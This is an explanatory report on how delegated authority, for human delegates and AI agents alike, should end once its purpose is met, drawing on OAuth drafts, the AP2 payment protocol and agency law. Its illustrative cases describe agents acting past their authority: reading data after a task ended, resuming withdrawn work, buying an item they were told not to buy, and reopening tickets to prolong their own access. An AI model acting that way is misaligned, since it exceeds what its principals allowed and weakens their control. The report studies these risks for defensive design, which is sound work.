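# Ending delegated authority when its purpose is met, and deciding whether a task is over

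## Why authority can outlast the task it was granted for

Delegated authority is power that one party lends another to act on its behalf. A homeowner lets an estate agent sell a house, and a company lets a buyer sign purchase orders. Firms now also lend authority to AI agents, which are programs built around a language model. These agents choose their own steps and can read files, send messages or spend money. Whoever lends authority must also decide when it ends. Sometimes they can set a date, but often the natural end is when the job is finished, and someone has to notice that it is finished and withdraw the authority.

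In this report, the *grantor* is the person or body that lends the authority, called the "principal" in agency law. The *delegate* is the person or AI system that acts under it. The legal term is "agent", which can be confusing because the word now also means a kind of software. The *grant* is the record of what the delegate may do, for what purpose, and what ends the authority.

Suppose an office manager lets an AI system buy forty chairs for a new office. An *ending event* is a named occurrence that permanently ends the permission, such as the order going through or the firm calling off the move. A *standing condition* must stay true for the permission to last. For instance, the head of facilities, whose budget pays for the chairs, must still hold that job. A *time limit* ends the permission on a fixed date, such as 30 June, whether or not the system has bought the chairs. If the system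 can still place orders after it has bought the forty chairs, it has *lingering authority*, which is usable power that no longer has a purpose.

Software delegates usually present an *access token* to the services they use, rather than the grant itself. An access token is a digital credential that a service accepts as proof that a request is permitted, usually for a limited period. Many of these tokens follow OAuth 2.0, the standard used when a person lets an app read their calendar. An OAuth token carries permissions called scopes, which are coarse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that a scope for reading files leaves out the purpose of the task, the documents it concerns, the people who may receive the results, and any requirement that access end when the task is complete. The token that reaches the furniture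 supplier's server therefore carries only part of the office manager's grant, something like "may place orders until 5 PM".

### The finance chief's research agent

Karl McGuinness, formerly chief product architect at the identity company Okta and a contributor to OAuth standards, gives an example of authority outlasting its task. The finance chief of a company preparing to go public authorises an AI research agent to read unpublished financial figures, analyse the board's exposure and prepare a presentation. The board approves the presentation at 2:00 PM. At 2:05, the agent is still pulling figures and passing every access check.

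None of the company's access controls stops the agent from reading financial data after the vote. Its token has not expired, and the access policy still permits it to read that data. Just-in-time provisioning issues a credential only when a job needs one, but this credential was issued for a real job. The identity systems have sent each other no alerts, because nobody has stolen a password or changed roles. The monitoring software flags unusual behaviour, and the agent is reading the same figures it read before the vote.

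These checks all work correctly, but they compare each request with records that don't include the reason for the access. This also hinders later investigation, because the log shows a run of permitted requests without marking when the work ended. An auditor can't use it to distinguish the reads at 1:55, before the work ended, from those at 2:05, after it.

An engineer might argue that existing tools are nearly enough when combined. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a client attach structured details, including a purpose, to its request for a token, and this could be used with short-lived tokens, warning signals and a policy check on every request. McGuinness answers that the client states its purpose once, at the start; that the agent simply renews a fifteen-minute token; and that a signal that the work is over must come from a system that holds that fact. The answer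 is sound, but it makes the gap smaller than the example first suggests. A policy engine could refuse the 2:05 request if somebody kept an entry reading "board presentation: approved" where the engine could look it up. The missing parts are the entry and a party responsible for keeping it true.

The source of the stated purpose also matters. Surapani and colleagues warn that rules that use facts about a request are only as good as the way those facts are captured. If the running software cannot reliably supply the purpose, the rules either block too many requests or depend on facts from the model they are supposed to restrain.

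The example is invented, including the premise that the board's approval ended the task, and it is simpler than what happens in most offices. A finance chief might well want the agent available all evening for the directors' follow-up questions, in which case the reads at 2:05 are ordinary work. No token or access rule can determine whether the task was over.

### Credential, session, policy and purpose

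Four things are easy to run together here, and each can be valid while the others are not.

A credential is valid if it is genuine and unexpired. If someone cancels a project at 2 PM and scheduled maintenance replaces the agent's old credential with a new one at 3 AM the next morning, the agent has a valid credential even though its project has been cancelled.

The *session* is the saved state that lets interrupted work continue: the conversation so far, the files, the queue of remaining steps, and the open connections to tools. It belongs to the harness, the program that runs the model and connects it to those tools. Suppose a manager lends an agent her authority for a three-week project and leaves the company in the second week. The personnel department closes her accounts, but the agent's workspace and queue are intact and will restart on command, even though the person who granted its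 authority no longer works there.

The *policy* determines whether an individual request is allowed. A rule that lets research agents read financial data remains in force even when no agent is running, holds a live token or has work to do.

The purpose can also remain after the means of achieving it are gone. An office manager may still want forty chairs after the laptop has failed, the token has expired, and a new rule has blocked the supplier's website.

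In a well-run organisation, an authorization server issues tokens, the harness stores sessions, and administrators write policy. Often nobody is responsible for keeping track of purpose, and people are tempted to infer it from one of the other three. In *The Mission Is the Missing Abstraction for Agents* (2026), an overview published on his own site on 6 June, McGuinness objects in particular to inferring it from the session, because a runtime surviving a restart is no evidence that the task behind it did. His technical proposal, *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (2026), draws a similar distinction within OAuth by examining the objects that come close to recording the task. A scope expresses authority without the task it serves. An access token is a short-lived extract. A refresh token preserves a client's ability to get new access tokens. A consent record proves that somebody once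 said yes, but does not control the work that follows.

### Why the gap used to matter less

For a long time, organisations could grant authority without recording its purpose, because the person using it knew what it was for and stopped when the work was done. In *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, an editor's draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci, Caballero and Karp say that a person who loses authority in the middle of a task stops, but an autonomous agent with no way to refer the matter to a human keeps going.

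People keep permissions long after they need them, which is why companies run periodic access reviews. But people usually don't use these leftover permissions. An accountant who finished an audit in March has no reason to open the files in April. An agent with steps left in its queue, however, will carry them out, using whatever permissions they require.

Three ordinary engineering features can keep an agent's authority going after its task is over: sessions resume after a crash or restart, failed steps retry, and credentials renew. When an access token is about to expire, the client sends its refresh token to the authorization server, which checks that the refresh token is genuine and hasn't been revoked, then issues a new access token. The server need not check whether the task is finished. If each access token lasts fifteen minutes, an agent running around the clock uses ninety-six of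 these short-lived tokens a day under a grant that has no end date.

McGuinness describes a case with all three features. A team approves a coding agent to add a new login method. The agent runs for an hour, starts a second agent to repair tests, and submits its changes for review. A reviewer finds a risky database change and freezes the branch, and the approval is withdrawn in the company's governance system, but nobody notifies the harness. The next morning the session resumes, the second agent finishes its retries, and the first agent updates the submission. Users want work to continue after they close their laptops, and every component here did what its builders intended.

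Sessions are arguably the worst place for authority to accumulate. A token expires, and the client must return to an issuer to renew it, so the issuer has regular chances to refuse. Engineers design sessions to avoid such interruptions. The problem is worse if helper agents inherit the parent's files, connections and credentials merely because the parent started them, since no one has issued the helpers anything that could be withdrawn separately.

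Bucci and colleagues use "ghost execution" to describe valid credentials that continue to authorise actions after their purpose has ended. They class it as a time-of-check-to-time-of-use error, a type long known to security engineers, in which a program checks a fact and relies on it later, after the fact has changed. In ghost execution, days can pass between the check and the use.

### What a clock gets wrong

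A time limit on delegated authority is better than no limit, but it can end the authority too late or too early. A token can remain valid after the task is done, or it can expire halfway through, which forces a new authorization without restoring the purpose of the old one. Surapani and colleagues treat both problems as *authorization decay*, which they define as authority that was valid at one point becoming stale, excessive or ambiguous as the work evolves. The task may be complete, the user may have changed the instructions, the object may have become more sensitive, or something may have corrupted the context the agent works from. Expiry addresses only part of this problem. Their paper is a narrative review of 89 sources, so the term classifies failures but doesn't measure how common they are.

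To illustrate the first error, suppose a concert hall cancels a show and gives an AI agent seven days' access to its ticketing system to refund the audience. The agent finishes on the second day but can still move money out of the hall's account for the other five. On the fourth day, a stalled job in its queue restarts and refunds two hundred people again.

The second error could occur at a clinic that has an agent copy nine thousand appointment records to a new system, with access that ends at midnight on Friday. A network fault delays the work by six hours, so only about two thirds of the records have been copied when the access ends. On Monday the receptionists have two systems, neither complete. The administrator understandably allows a month of access for the next job.

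Extending a time limit to avoid cutting off long runs of a task leaves authority in place after short runs end, and no fixed limit prevents both errors. If a task takes three days in nine runs out of ten and nine days in the tenth, a three-day limit cuts off one run in ten. A nine-day limit cuts off none, but leaves six days of spare authority in nine runs out of ten, an average of 5.4 days per run. Any limit in between is worse than three days, because it still cuts off the long run and adds idle days to the short ones. Only someone who knew in advance how long each run would take could set the limit correctly.

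More frequent human checks also have a drawback. Surapani and colleagues note that too many reauthorization requests tire people out, until they click a broad option to remember their approval, which in effect creates a standing grant. They propose that systems track the task's own lifetime, the state of the workflow and the number of actions so far alongside the token's lifetime, since a call that is proper as a task's first step may be improper as its fiftieth. Bucci and colleagues use time limits to shorten the period in which anyone can use a stale grant, but not to replace the duty to end authority once its justification has gone. That modest role seems about right. For some work, a time limit is enough. McGuinness leaves single requests and very short authorizations to ordinary OAuth, because in those cases the credential lasts only as long as the task.

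### Proposals for recording the purpose

For longer work, he proposes writing down the purpose as a separate object. He called it a mandate in earlier posts on his site, comparing it to a power of attorney, and a mission in later ones. It would hold the purpose, limits, conditions and ending events, and someone could revoke it independently of any token. In the OAuth version, the authorization server records the mission when a person approves it and stops issuing or renewing tokens once the mission is no longer active. Revoking the mission does not undo what the agent has already done, and a separate, optional layer judges individual actions against the mission.

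These are proposals. The OAuth document is an individual Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains OAuth. Its first version dates from July 2026, expires on 7 January 2027, and may be cited only as work in progress. The Decentralized Identity Foundation lists no ratified version of its threat model either. *The Mission Is the Missing Abstraction for Agents* says that the mission object in another draft protocol, AAuth, was developed independently. That is some sign of convergence, but only among a few drafts, and it is still far from adoption.

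In the draft's basic form, a mission has three states: active, revoked and expired. A fourth state, "completed", appears only in an optional companion document. Without that document, the mission for a finished task ends only if a person or program detects that the task is done and revokes the mission, or if the mission expires.

Even when a grant has a place to record its ending, someone must still decide which events should end it and who or what can determine that they have happened. The purchase of forty chairs might be over when the order goes through, when the chairs arrive, or when the return period has passed. Sometimes software can detect the event. If an agent's only job is to watch a proposed code change and announce when it merges, the code repository records the merge, and software can use that record to close the grant. Ending a grant on the board's approval at 2:00 PM, by contrast,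 requires a *completion judgement*, which is a decision by a person, a test or a model about whether the purpose has been achieved. It then requires a *completion signal*, the message or record that carries the judgement to the systems that enforce the grant. The directors of the finance chief's company had made the judgement, but nobody had sent the signal.

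## How the law of agency ends authority when its purpose is accomplished

An estate agent's authority to sell a house ends when she sells it, and the owner does not have to tell her so. Chest of Books' *By Terms Of Original Agreement*, a passage from an old legal textbook, similarly says that the authority to sell a piece of land ends when the sale is done. Agency law is therefore a working model of authority that ends with its purpose. Courts have also had to apply it to people who disagreed about whether the authority had ended, or who did not know that it had.

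Two American texts state the rules in detail. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, drew the rules in its *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) from court decisions. Restatements are not statutes, but judges often follow them. The *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006) is a model statute that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL) drafted for American states to adopt. It covers powers of attorney, documents people use to let a relative or adviser handle their property.

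### Where the two texts put a finished job

Section 3.06 of the Restatement lists six ways for a delegate's authority to end: the delegate's death, the grantor's death (with equivalents for companies that close), the grantor's loss of capacity, an agreement or a change of circumstances, revocation or resignation, and anything else that a statute specifies. The list does not include finishing the job, although the previous version, the Restatement (Second), treated accomplishment of the authorised act, specified events and changed circumstances as separate topics.

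In the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a finished job has to fall under section 3.09. That section ends authority either as the parties agreed or when circumstances arise from which "the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal no longer would assent". If an owner authorises "the sale of my house", a court could read the sale as the agreed ending. If she said nothing about an ending, her estate agent should still conclude after the sale that she doesn't want the house sold again. The authority ends on either reading, but the second depends on the agent's judgement.

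The Uniform Act is blunter. Under section 110(a)(5), a power of attorney terminates when its purpose "is accomplished", whatever anyone has or hasn't concluded.

| Event | Restatement (Third) | Uniform Act, section 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose accomplished | No separate rule; comes in through § 3.09 | Ends the power, (a)(5) |
| Agreed date or event | Ends authority, § 3.09(1) | Ends the power, (a)(4) |
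| Changed circumstances | End authority once the delegate should draw the conclusion, § 3.09(2) | No rule |
| Revocation by the grantor | Takes effect when the delegate has notice, § 3.10(1) | Ends the power or the delegate's authority, (a)(3) and (b)(1) |
| Grantor's death | Takes effect when the delegate has notice, § 3.07(2) | Ends the power, (a)(1) |
| Grantor's incapacity | Takes effect when the delegate has notice that it is permanent or that a court has ruled on it, § 3.08(1) | Ends the power only if it is not "durable", (a)(2) |
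| Divorce from a delegate spouse | No rule | Filing the case ends the spouse's authority, (b)(3) |
| Passage of time alone | No rule | Does not end authority, (c) |

The Act does not mention changed circumstances, but this omission matters less than it seems because section 121 lets the general law fill gaps. The Act and the Restatement differ more in how they treat a delegate who does not know that the authority has ended. Under most of the Restatement's termination rules, whether authority has ended depends partly on what the delegate knows. Under the Act, the power ends when the terminating event occurs, whether or not the delegate knows of it, but subsection (d) protects anyone who continues to act in good faith without "actual knowledge" that the power has ended.

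Some states that adopted the Act changed its wording about purpose. The New Hampshire General Court's *Termination of Power of Attorney or Agent's Authority* repeats the wording exactly, but the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Termination of power of attorney or agent's authority* requires accomplishment of the "express purpose". The Michigan Legislature's *Termination of power of attorney or agents authority* (2023) confines the rule to a power that the grantor intended only for "a specified, limited purpose". Neither the Colorado nor the Michigan section gives a reason for its wording. Suppose a father gives his daughter a general power over his finances after a stroke, and then recovers. Under the uniform wording, somebody could argue that the purpose was to cover his illness and that the power has lapsed. In Michigan, that argument fails unless he intended the power only for his illness.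 Ending a power when its purpose is accomplished works if the grantor had one narrow job in mind, but it works badly for a general power.

Under the Act, a power also does not lapse with age unless the document sets an end date. In general agency law, by contrast, an agency with no agreed end lasts for a reasonable time, according to USLegal's *Duration and Termination of Agency*, a guide on a legal-forms site. That period depends on the nature of the act, the formality of the authorisation and how likely the grantor's purposes are to change. Anyone who claims that an agency has ended has to prove it.

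By default, the Act gives nobody the job of determining that a power's purpose has been accomplished. For a power that starts on a future event, section 109 lets the grantor name a person to determine in writing that the event has happened. If the event is the grantor's own incapacity and she has named nobody, a doctor can make the determination or, if she is missing or detained, a lawyer, judge or official can. Section 110 has no matching provision for the end of a power, but a drafter can add one, since a power may set its own terms for ending.

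The Act ends a spouse's authority when a divorce case is filed, because the filing leaves a dated public record and nobody has to make a judgement. The grantor presumably cares more about whether she still trusts her husband with her bank account, but a clerk can't look that up. In the national survey behind the Act, more than 70 per cent of responses favoured ending a spouse's authority on divorce, and the commissioners moved the cut-off earlier, to the day of filing. They also let the grantor override it, because some couples divorce for reasons unconnected with trust, such as qualifying for public benefits during a catastrophic illness.

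Under the Restatement, a record can also settle whether a power given as security has ended. For example, a borrower might give her lender the power to sell her shares if she defaults. She can't ordinarily revoke this power, because it exists to protect the lender. But under section 3.13 it ends when the debt is discharged, which anyone can check by looking at whether she has paid.

### What the delegate has to work out

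Most delegations don't involve a debt to pay off, and for those the American Law Institute's test relies heavily on the delegate's judgment. Under section 2.01, a delegate has actual authority only if, when he acts, he reasonably believes that the grantor wishes him to act, so he has to consider the question again with each act. A human analyst in the position of McGuinness's research agent would have to ask himself at 2:05, five minutes after the board's vote, whether the finance chief still wanted him in those files. Permission from last week would be evidence of her wishes, but it might not be enough.

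Open Textbooks for Hong Kong illustrates changed circumstances with a delegate who is told to buy silver. The price doubles overnight, and according to the textbook he can reasonably infer that his authority has ended or is at least suspended. To infer this, he has to notice the new price, know why his grantor wanted silver, and predict how she would react. He should stop if she is an investor who thought silver was cheap. But a silversmith who must deliver a dinner service on Friday may want the metal at almost any price, and he would let her down by stopping. The price change is the same in both cases, so a rule based only on price would give the wrong answer in one of them.

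The words "should reasonably" make the test objective, so a delegate who honestly misses what any sensible person would have seen still loses his authority. If the grantor changes her mind but gives no sign of it, the authority continues until she tells the delegate.

The same test works fairly well for jobs that turn out to be unfinished. Suppose an estate agent gets a buyer's signature on Tuesday, but the buyer's bank refuses the loan on Friday. Her authority ended on Tuesday if "sale" meant a signed contract, but continued if it meant a transfer of ownership. Under section 3.09(2), the question is instead whether the owner would want her to show the house again on Saturday, and most owners would. However, she earns a commission on a sale, so she has a reason to conclude that the owner would want this even when it is doubtful. The law relies on her duty of loyalty and her ability to call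 the owner and ask.

Courts can more easily tell when an agency ended if the parties agreed on an end date. Chest of Books' *Termination Of The Relation* reports a case in which Gundlach and Esler had appointed Fischer as their agent under a contract that ran until 1 October 1867, and several people had signed a bond for him. Gundlach and Esler kept supplying Fischer with machines after that date, and he failed to account for some of the money. They sued the people who had signed the bond. The court held that an agency with an agreed end date terminates automatically on that date, so the signers owed nothing for what Fischer did later, even though he and his suppliers had carried on business as usual.

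USLegal cites a 1943 Texas decision, *Renchie v. John Hancock*, for the rule that an agency with a specific purpose ends once that purpose is accomplished. The rule doesn't define what accomplishes the purpose, so a judge has to determine that from the parties' words and conduct. If the contract had run "until Fischer has sold the machines", the court would have had to decide whether a machine counted as sold when a customer had taken it home without paying, or had brought it back.

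Carrying on past the end of a fixed term can also create new authority. According to USLegal, if the parties continue as before, courts presume, unless someone shows otherwise, that they have renewed the arrangement for a similar period. A one-year agency can therefore be extended for a second year without an explicit agreement.

### Who bears the loss when nobody knew

Authority can end without the delegate or the people he deals with hearing of it. Under the older common-law rule, as Chest of Books' *Termination Of Agent's Authority* summarises it, the grantor's death revoked the delegate's power even if neither he nor the other party knew of the death. Several courts found this too harsh and required notice, unless the delegate had to perform the act in the grantor's name. In *In re Capuzzi Estate* (2004), the Michigan Supreme Court still called it well settled that death revokes authority,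 except where the delegate holds his own interest in the subject matter. The Restatement keeps that principle but delays its effect until the delegate has notice.

The English case of *Yonge v Toynbee*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1910, shows how the severe approach could harm a delegate. A client told his solicitors to defend a threatened lawsuit. Before it began, he became of unsound mind, which ended their authority. Unaware of this, the solicitors entered an appearance, delivered a defence and took further steps in the case. When the plaintiff's solicitor found out, he asked the court to strike out the proceedings and make the client's solicitors pay the plaintiff's costs themselves. The court agreed, reasoning that by acting for the client, the solicitors had implicitly guaranteed that they had authority to do so, when they no longer did.

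The Law Reform Commission of British Columbia's *Report on the Law of Agency* (1975) called the case a striking example of this liability and recommended the opposite rule, that a delegate who doesn't know his authority has ended should not be liable to anyone as a result. The commission also asked why the grantor should bear the loss when she may be just as innocent. It answered that she created the risk by putting the delegate in a position to harm others, and that she should bear the burden of having a delegate because she takes the benefit. It admitted that the second argument is weaker against a paid delegate. It thought the broader justification was commercial, since business depends on people being able to believe that they have "got a deal".

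The commission's report gives an example that would also fit a trading program. A grantor gives a delegate shares to sell if the price reaches a certain level, then dies. The delegate, unaware of the death, sells at that level, and the price keeps rising. Under general principles the delegate would owe the grantor's heirs the difference, although the commission knew of no case directly on the point. Under its proposed rule, the heirs would bear the loss.

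Third parties have a separate protection called apparent authority. If a firm has led a furniture supplier to believe that an employee buys for it, the employee can bind the firm for as long as that belief is reasonable. Under section 3.11 of the Restatement, the end of actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority. So if the firm withdraws the employee's authority on Monday but nobody tells the supplier, the firm may still have to pay for chairs he orders on Wednesday. The firm may recover the money from him, because a delegate has a duty to act only within his actual authority. According to USLegal, businesses that have dealt with the delegate before need actual notice, while a published announcement is enough for everyone else.

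International drafting also separates the two relationships. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute that works on common rules of private law, drafted an article on the termination of authority that covers only how termination affects third parties. The duties that grantor and delegate owe each other depend on their agreement and the applicable national law.

How much a person must know before losing these protections is disputed. Suppose a woman holds a power to sell her brother's boat, and he sells it himself. A neighbour mentions that strangers have been sailing it, but she signs a contract with a second buyer without ringing her brother. The Uniform Act tests for actual knowledge, which she lacked, so if she acted in good faith, the contract binds her brother even though he no longer has the boat. The Law Reform Commission of British Columbia also first proposed testing only for knowledge,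 but two of the people it consulted objected that a delegate could then benefit by not asking. It changed its recommendation so that knowledge would include circumstances that "would put a reasonable man on his inquiry", which the neighbour's remark probably would.

British Columbia's existing statute had two devices for reducing the uncertainty. The first, which was not much use, let a third party rely on the delegate's sworn declaration that he knew of nothing ending his power. The English Law Commission thought a similar provision in England was a waste of money, because an honest delegate stops when he learns that his power is over and a dishonest one will sign a false declaration. The second was a public register, which meant that a buyer of land didn't have to depend on the delegate's word. The grantor or her successors could file a notice of termination at the Land Registry Office,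 which would then refuse to register documents that the delegate signed after his authority ended, even if he and the buyer were both unaware that it had ended.

### Software as the delegate

None of these rules applies directly to a computer program. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency, states that a machine or program "cannot be an agent", even when it acts as an intermediary. The Restatement's definition supports this view because it requires an agent to be a person who agrees to act under another's control. Kleinberger wrote this long before companies let language models make purchases, but on his view the AI system that buys forty chairs is the office manager's tool, and its orders are hers or the firm's.

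Engineers can still borrow from the design by having a service check authority at each act, as section 2.01 does, instead of relying on what was true when someone issued a credential. The service can itself consult a register of ended grants, which serves the same purpose as the land registry. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *By Operation of Law* (2016), a delegate's death also ends the authority of the subagents he appointed, unless the grantor expressly agreed that it should continue. Applied to software, that rule would have stopped the second coding agent in McGuinness's example from finishing its retries after the first agent's approval had ended.

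The rules on knowledge are harder to apply to programs. A program may receive a message that the project is cancelled and carry on regardless, or the cancellation may be recorded in a database that the program isn't instructed to read. Asking what the program "actually knew" doesn't help much in either case. British Columbia's broader standard is more useful because a designer can turn a duty to inquire into a step before every purchase, in which the program looks up the project's status and stops if the lookup fails. A rule that protected late acts whenever the program had received no notice would reward whoever built it without that step.

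Agency law's approach to liability does not work for a program. The Restatement can leave so much to a human delegate's judgement because his grantor can sue him if he breaks his duties of loyalty and obedience. The Uniform Act also lists other people who may ask a court to review what he has done. A program has no money and cannot be a defendant, so any loss falls on the firm that used it, its maker, or the supplier who trusted it. That risk gives the firm good reason to end the grant promptly, but it gives the program no reason to conclude, at 2:05, that the finance chief would no longer assent.

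The test also depends on having a judge. "Should reasonably conclude" is tolerable as a legal standard because a judge can apply it months later, with witnesses and the full correspondence, and award damages if the delegate was wrong. A server that receives a request for financial data has to answer at once, using whatever records it can reach. The firm therefore has to do some of the judge's work beforehand by writing down which events would have led the finance chief to withdraw her consent.

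## Choosing the events that end a grant

Some events that could end a grant are easier to check than others. An office manager can look up whether a supplier has accepted an order, but she may struggle to tell whether the colleague who approved the budget still cares about the project. For each event she puts in a grant, she needs to know which record would show it, who can change that record, and whether the record is usually updated before or after the event happens. She also has to decide whether the event should end the grant for good, suspend it until someone fixes a problem, or require the delegate to ask for renewal.

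She can skip most of this work if the grant covers a single action, because using the grant then ends it.

### Grants that one action uses up

A signed cheque authorises one payment, and nobody has to revoke it after the bank has paid. *Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)* (Coetzee, 2026) proposes a similar device for software. Before acting, an agent declares the tool it will use, the exact parameters and the target. The issuer computes a short fingerprint of that declaration and puts it in a signed token, which should expire within seconds. When the agent makes the call, a checkpoint in front of the service computes the fingerprint of the actual request and refuses the request if the two fingerprints differ. The checkpoint also keeps a list of used tokens and refuses any token on it. If it can't read the list, it refuses all tokens, including unused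 ones.

If an attacker takes over an agent that holds a token to buy forty chairs from one supplier, the attacker can't use that token to pay anyone else. The token gives no protection if the declared action was a bad idea, and Coetzee leaves that question to a separate policy. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft marked as experimental, like several others in this field.

Exact matching is inconvenient even for one action. If the price is among the parameters and the supplier raises it by a dollar before the agent places the order, the fingerprints differ and the agent has to start again. The inconvenience grows when nobody can foresee the steps. An agent looking for a rounding error in a payroll program might open sixty files, choosing each based on what it found in the last, and it would need a separate token for each file.

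A person asked to approve all sixty would soon tire of reading them. If a program issues the tokens instead, it needs authority of its own. In Coetzee's design, that authority comes from a longer-lived root token, which sets the widest permission any single-use token can carry. The root token has an expiry time and can point to a list of revoked tokens. Single-use tokens reduce what a hijacked agent can do at any moment, but for long tasks the firm still has to decide which events should put the root token on the revocation list.

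Silverlock's article on Cloudflare's blog, *The Agent Access Model*, proposes a mid-sized grant that covers one run of one task. Someone approves a template in advance that lists what the task may access. Each run receives only the permissions that are both in the template and held by the person starting it, such as reading three database tables for ten minutes. The agent can take unforeseen steps within those limits without asking. If it needs a fourth table, someone has to authorise a new task, because a running task can lose permissions but never gain them.

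Many jobs consist of a long, unpredictable, mostly harmless search and a short commitment that is easy to describe but hard to undo. The agent can have a broad grant for the search and a single-use grant for the commitment. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) shows what can happen without separate grants. Someone tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it. The shop accepts the order because the access the customer approved weeks earlier includes checkout. The instruction not to buy exists only in the agent provider's records, which the shop can't see.

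### Purchases

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, makes that split for shopping. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since given it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes standards for signing in and proving identity. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the current version, which uses two signed documents called mandates. A checkout mandate shows the merchant which goods the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies what the agent may spend.

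Either mandate can be closed, authorising one particular basket, or open, setting conditions such as forty chairs of a certain model for no more than $8,000. If the buyer is present, she looks at the final basket and signs the closed mandates herself. If she will be away, she signs open mandates, and the agent later finds a basket that meets her conditions and signs closed mandates for it with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies then check the purchase against her conditions, using ordinary code rather than a language model.

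AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits that a buyer can put on payments:

| Limit | What it controls | Whether it brings the mandate to an end |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The time after which the mandate is invalid (an optional field) | Yes, if the buyer sets it |
| Execution date | The earliest and latest dates for a payment | Yes, after the latest date, if she sets one |
| Amount range | The size of each payment | No |
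| Recurrence | How often the agent may reuse the mandate, with an optional maximum number of payments | Only if she sets the maximum |
| Budget | The total that the agent may spend across repeated payments | In effect, once the money has gone |

The expiry field is optional, but AP2 recommends giving an open mandate the shortest lifetime in which the agent can finish the task. The mandates in its worked examples last one hour, which is long enough to buy trainers that are in stock but not to wait for a price to drop.

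An open mandate for a one-off purchase should also end when the purchase succeeds. The merchant has to return a signed receipt that accepts or rejects the checkout, and the payment processor returns another for the payment. Under AP2's *Agent Authorization*, the agent responds to a successful receipt by reducing what the open mandate still allows, often to nothing. The receipts are fairly good evidence because neither the agent nor its maker writes them, but the agent's own software makes the reduction. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* recognises that a manipulated agent might try to use one open mandate for several checkouts. It requires the agent's developers to keep the language model from tampering with the receipts, and it allows but doesn't require the payment companies to reject overlapping mandates. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests that ordinary code should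 check each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it. A firm that wants more assurance should ask its payment provider whether it refuses a second use of the same mandate.

A receipt can go missing after the payment has succeeded. An agent that treated a missing receipt as a failed payment would buy another forty chairs, so AP2 forbids it to try again until it receives a rejection. The purchase may then stall, but resolving that with a phone call is better than paying $8,000 for a duplicate order.

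The receipt can also end the grant too early. It shows that the merchant accepted the order, but the merchant might cancel the next day or deliver thirty-eight chairs, and by then the agent has no authority to buy replacements. Still, most orders don't need replacing, so it is sensible to end the power to order when the receipt arrives and make the agent ask for a new grant if something goes wrong. Whether the purchase is complete at that point is a separate question, and people will answer it differently depending on what they want from the purchase.

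AP2 defines no limits concerning the buyer's job or her employer's policies. Others can define new ones, but if a merchant doesn't recognise a condition, it has to treat that condition as failed and may then ask the buyer to approve the basket in person. A furniture shop could hardly check a condition about a customer's employment, since it can't see her personnel file. The buyer's employer needs to keep such conditions in its own grant and use them to control whether the agent may present a mandate.

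### Project closure

People usually close a project by changing a status field in a project register or ticketing system. Often many people can change that field, including the project manager, her deputies and team members tidying up old tickets. Some firms also automatically close any ticket nobody has touched for thirty days. An agent whose job includes updating tickets may be able to change the field too. If its grant lasts as long as the ticket stays open, the agent can extend its own authority by reopening the ticket, perhaps just because a retry failed and the ticket looked unfinished. The grant should depend on a field that the agent can read but not write.

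A project's status in the register tends to lag behind the facts. A team may decide in a meeting to abandon a project and move on to other work, but the manager updates the register three weeks later or never, because nobody on the team gains anything from updating it. Finance has a better reason to keep its records current, since closing a project's budget code stops people from charging things to it. A firm can set the grant to suspend automatically when either the register entry or the budget code is closed.

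A project or ticket can also close before the work is done. A manager might close phase one and open phase two under another number, which would cut off an agent in the middle of work the firm still wants. The thirty-day rule might close a ticket while the team waits for a landlord's reply. It makes sense to end the grant when a named person cancels or completes the project, and only to suspend it when the project goes on hold or an automatic rule closes the ticket. Suspension does little harm if someone can lift it with one decision, and that person will notice if the work was over.

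A closed project also leaves work behind. Suppose a firm calls off an office move the day after its agent ordered the chairs. If the whole grant ends at once, the agent can't cancel the order. If the grant stays in force so the agent can tidy up, the agent can also place new orders. The firm should end the power to make new commitments and issue a small separate grant for winding down, which ends when the last open order is cancelled or paid for.

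Silverlock's mechanism for preventing data leaks could also help here. In his example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with a firm's ledgers each night. Once the agent requests the report, the system removes the agent's access to the processor and to outside support staff, so it can only read two ledgers and post a summary to the finance team. The system withholds the report until every enforcement point has confirmed the change. Closing a project could narrow an agent's access in the same way, removing the supplier's order page but leaving the cancellation page.

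### When the budget owner drops out

Under agency law, a grantor's death or lasting incapacity is a reason for authority to end. A budget owner, though, normally delegates her firm's authority rather than her own. When she can no longer do the job, the firm usually still wants the chairs, but nobody is responsible for the spending. Suspending the grant and asking her successor to renew it is then better than ending it.

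If she leaves the company, the personnel department records her last day. Neither she nor the agent can easily alter that record, so it is one of the more reliable ones. But its dates can be misleading. An employee who moves between two subsidiaries may be recorded as leaving one and joining the other, which would suspend her grants for no reason. Someone who spends three months at home on paid notice remains an employee throughout, although she has stopped making decisions.

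Reassignment is easier to miss. If the head of facilities moves to marketing, she keeps her email address, login and employee number, so a condition that she must "still work here" is still met after she has lost any say over the facilities budget. The condition should instead name the post or the budget code, and should be checked against the finance department's list of approvers. Because that list may be out of date for a few weeks after a reorganisation, a change of department in the personnel record can also suspend the grant.

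A budget owner can also recuse herself from one decision while keeping her post, perhaps because her brother works for one of the suppliers. Neither the personnel record nor the list of approvers would show this. It is recorded only if she declares the conflict, in a register of conflicts or an email to a compliance officer. The firm should suspend the part of the grant that the conflict affects and give that decision to somebody else. If she helped write the specification before declaring the conflict, her replacement may want to review it too. Ending the whole grant would be excessive, and it would discourage budget owners from declaring conflicts.

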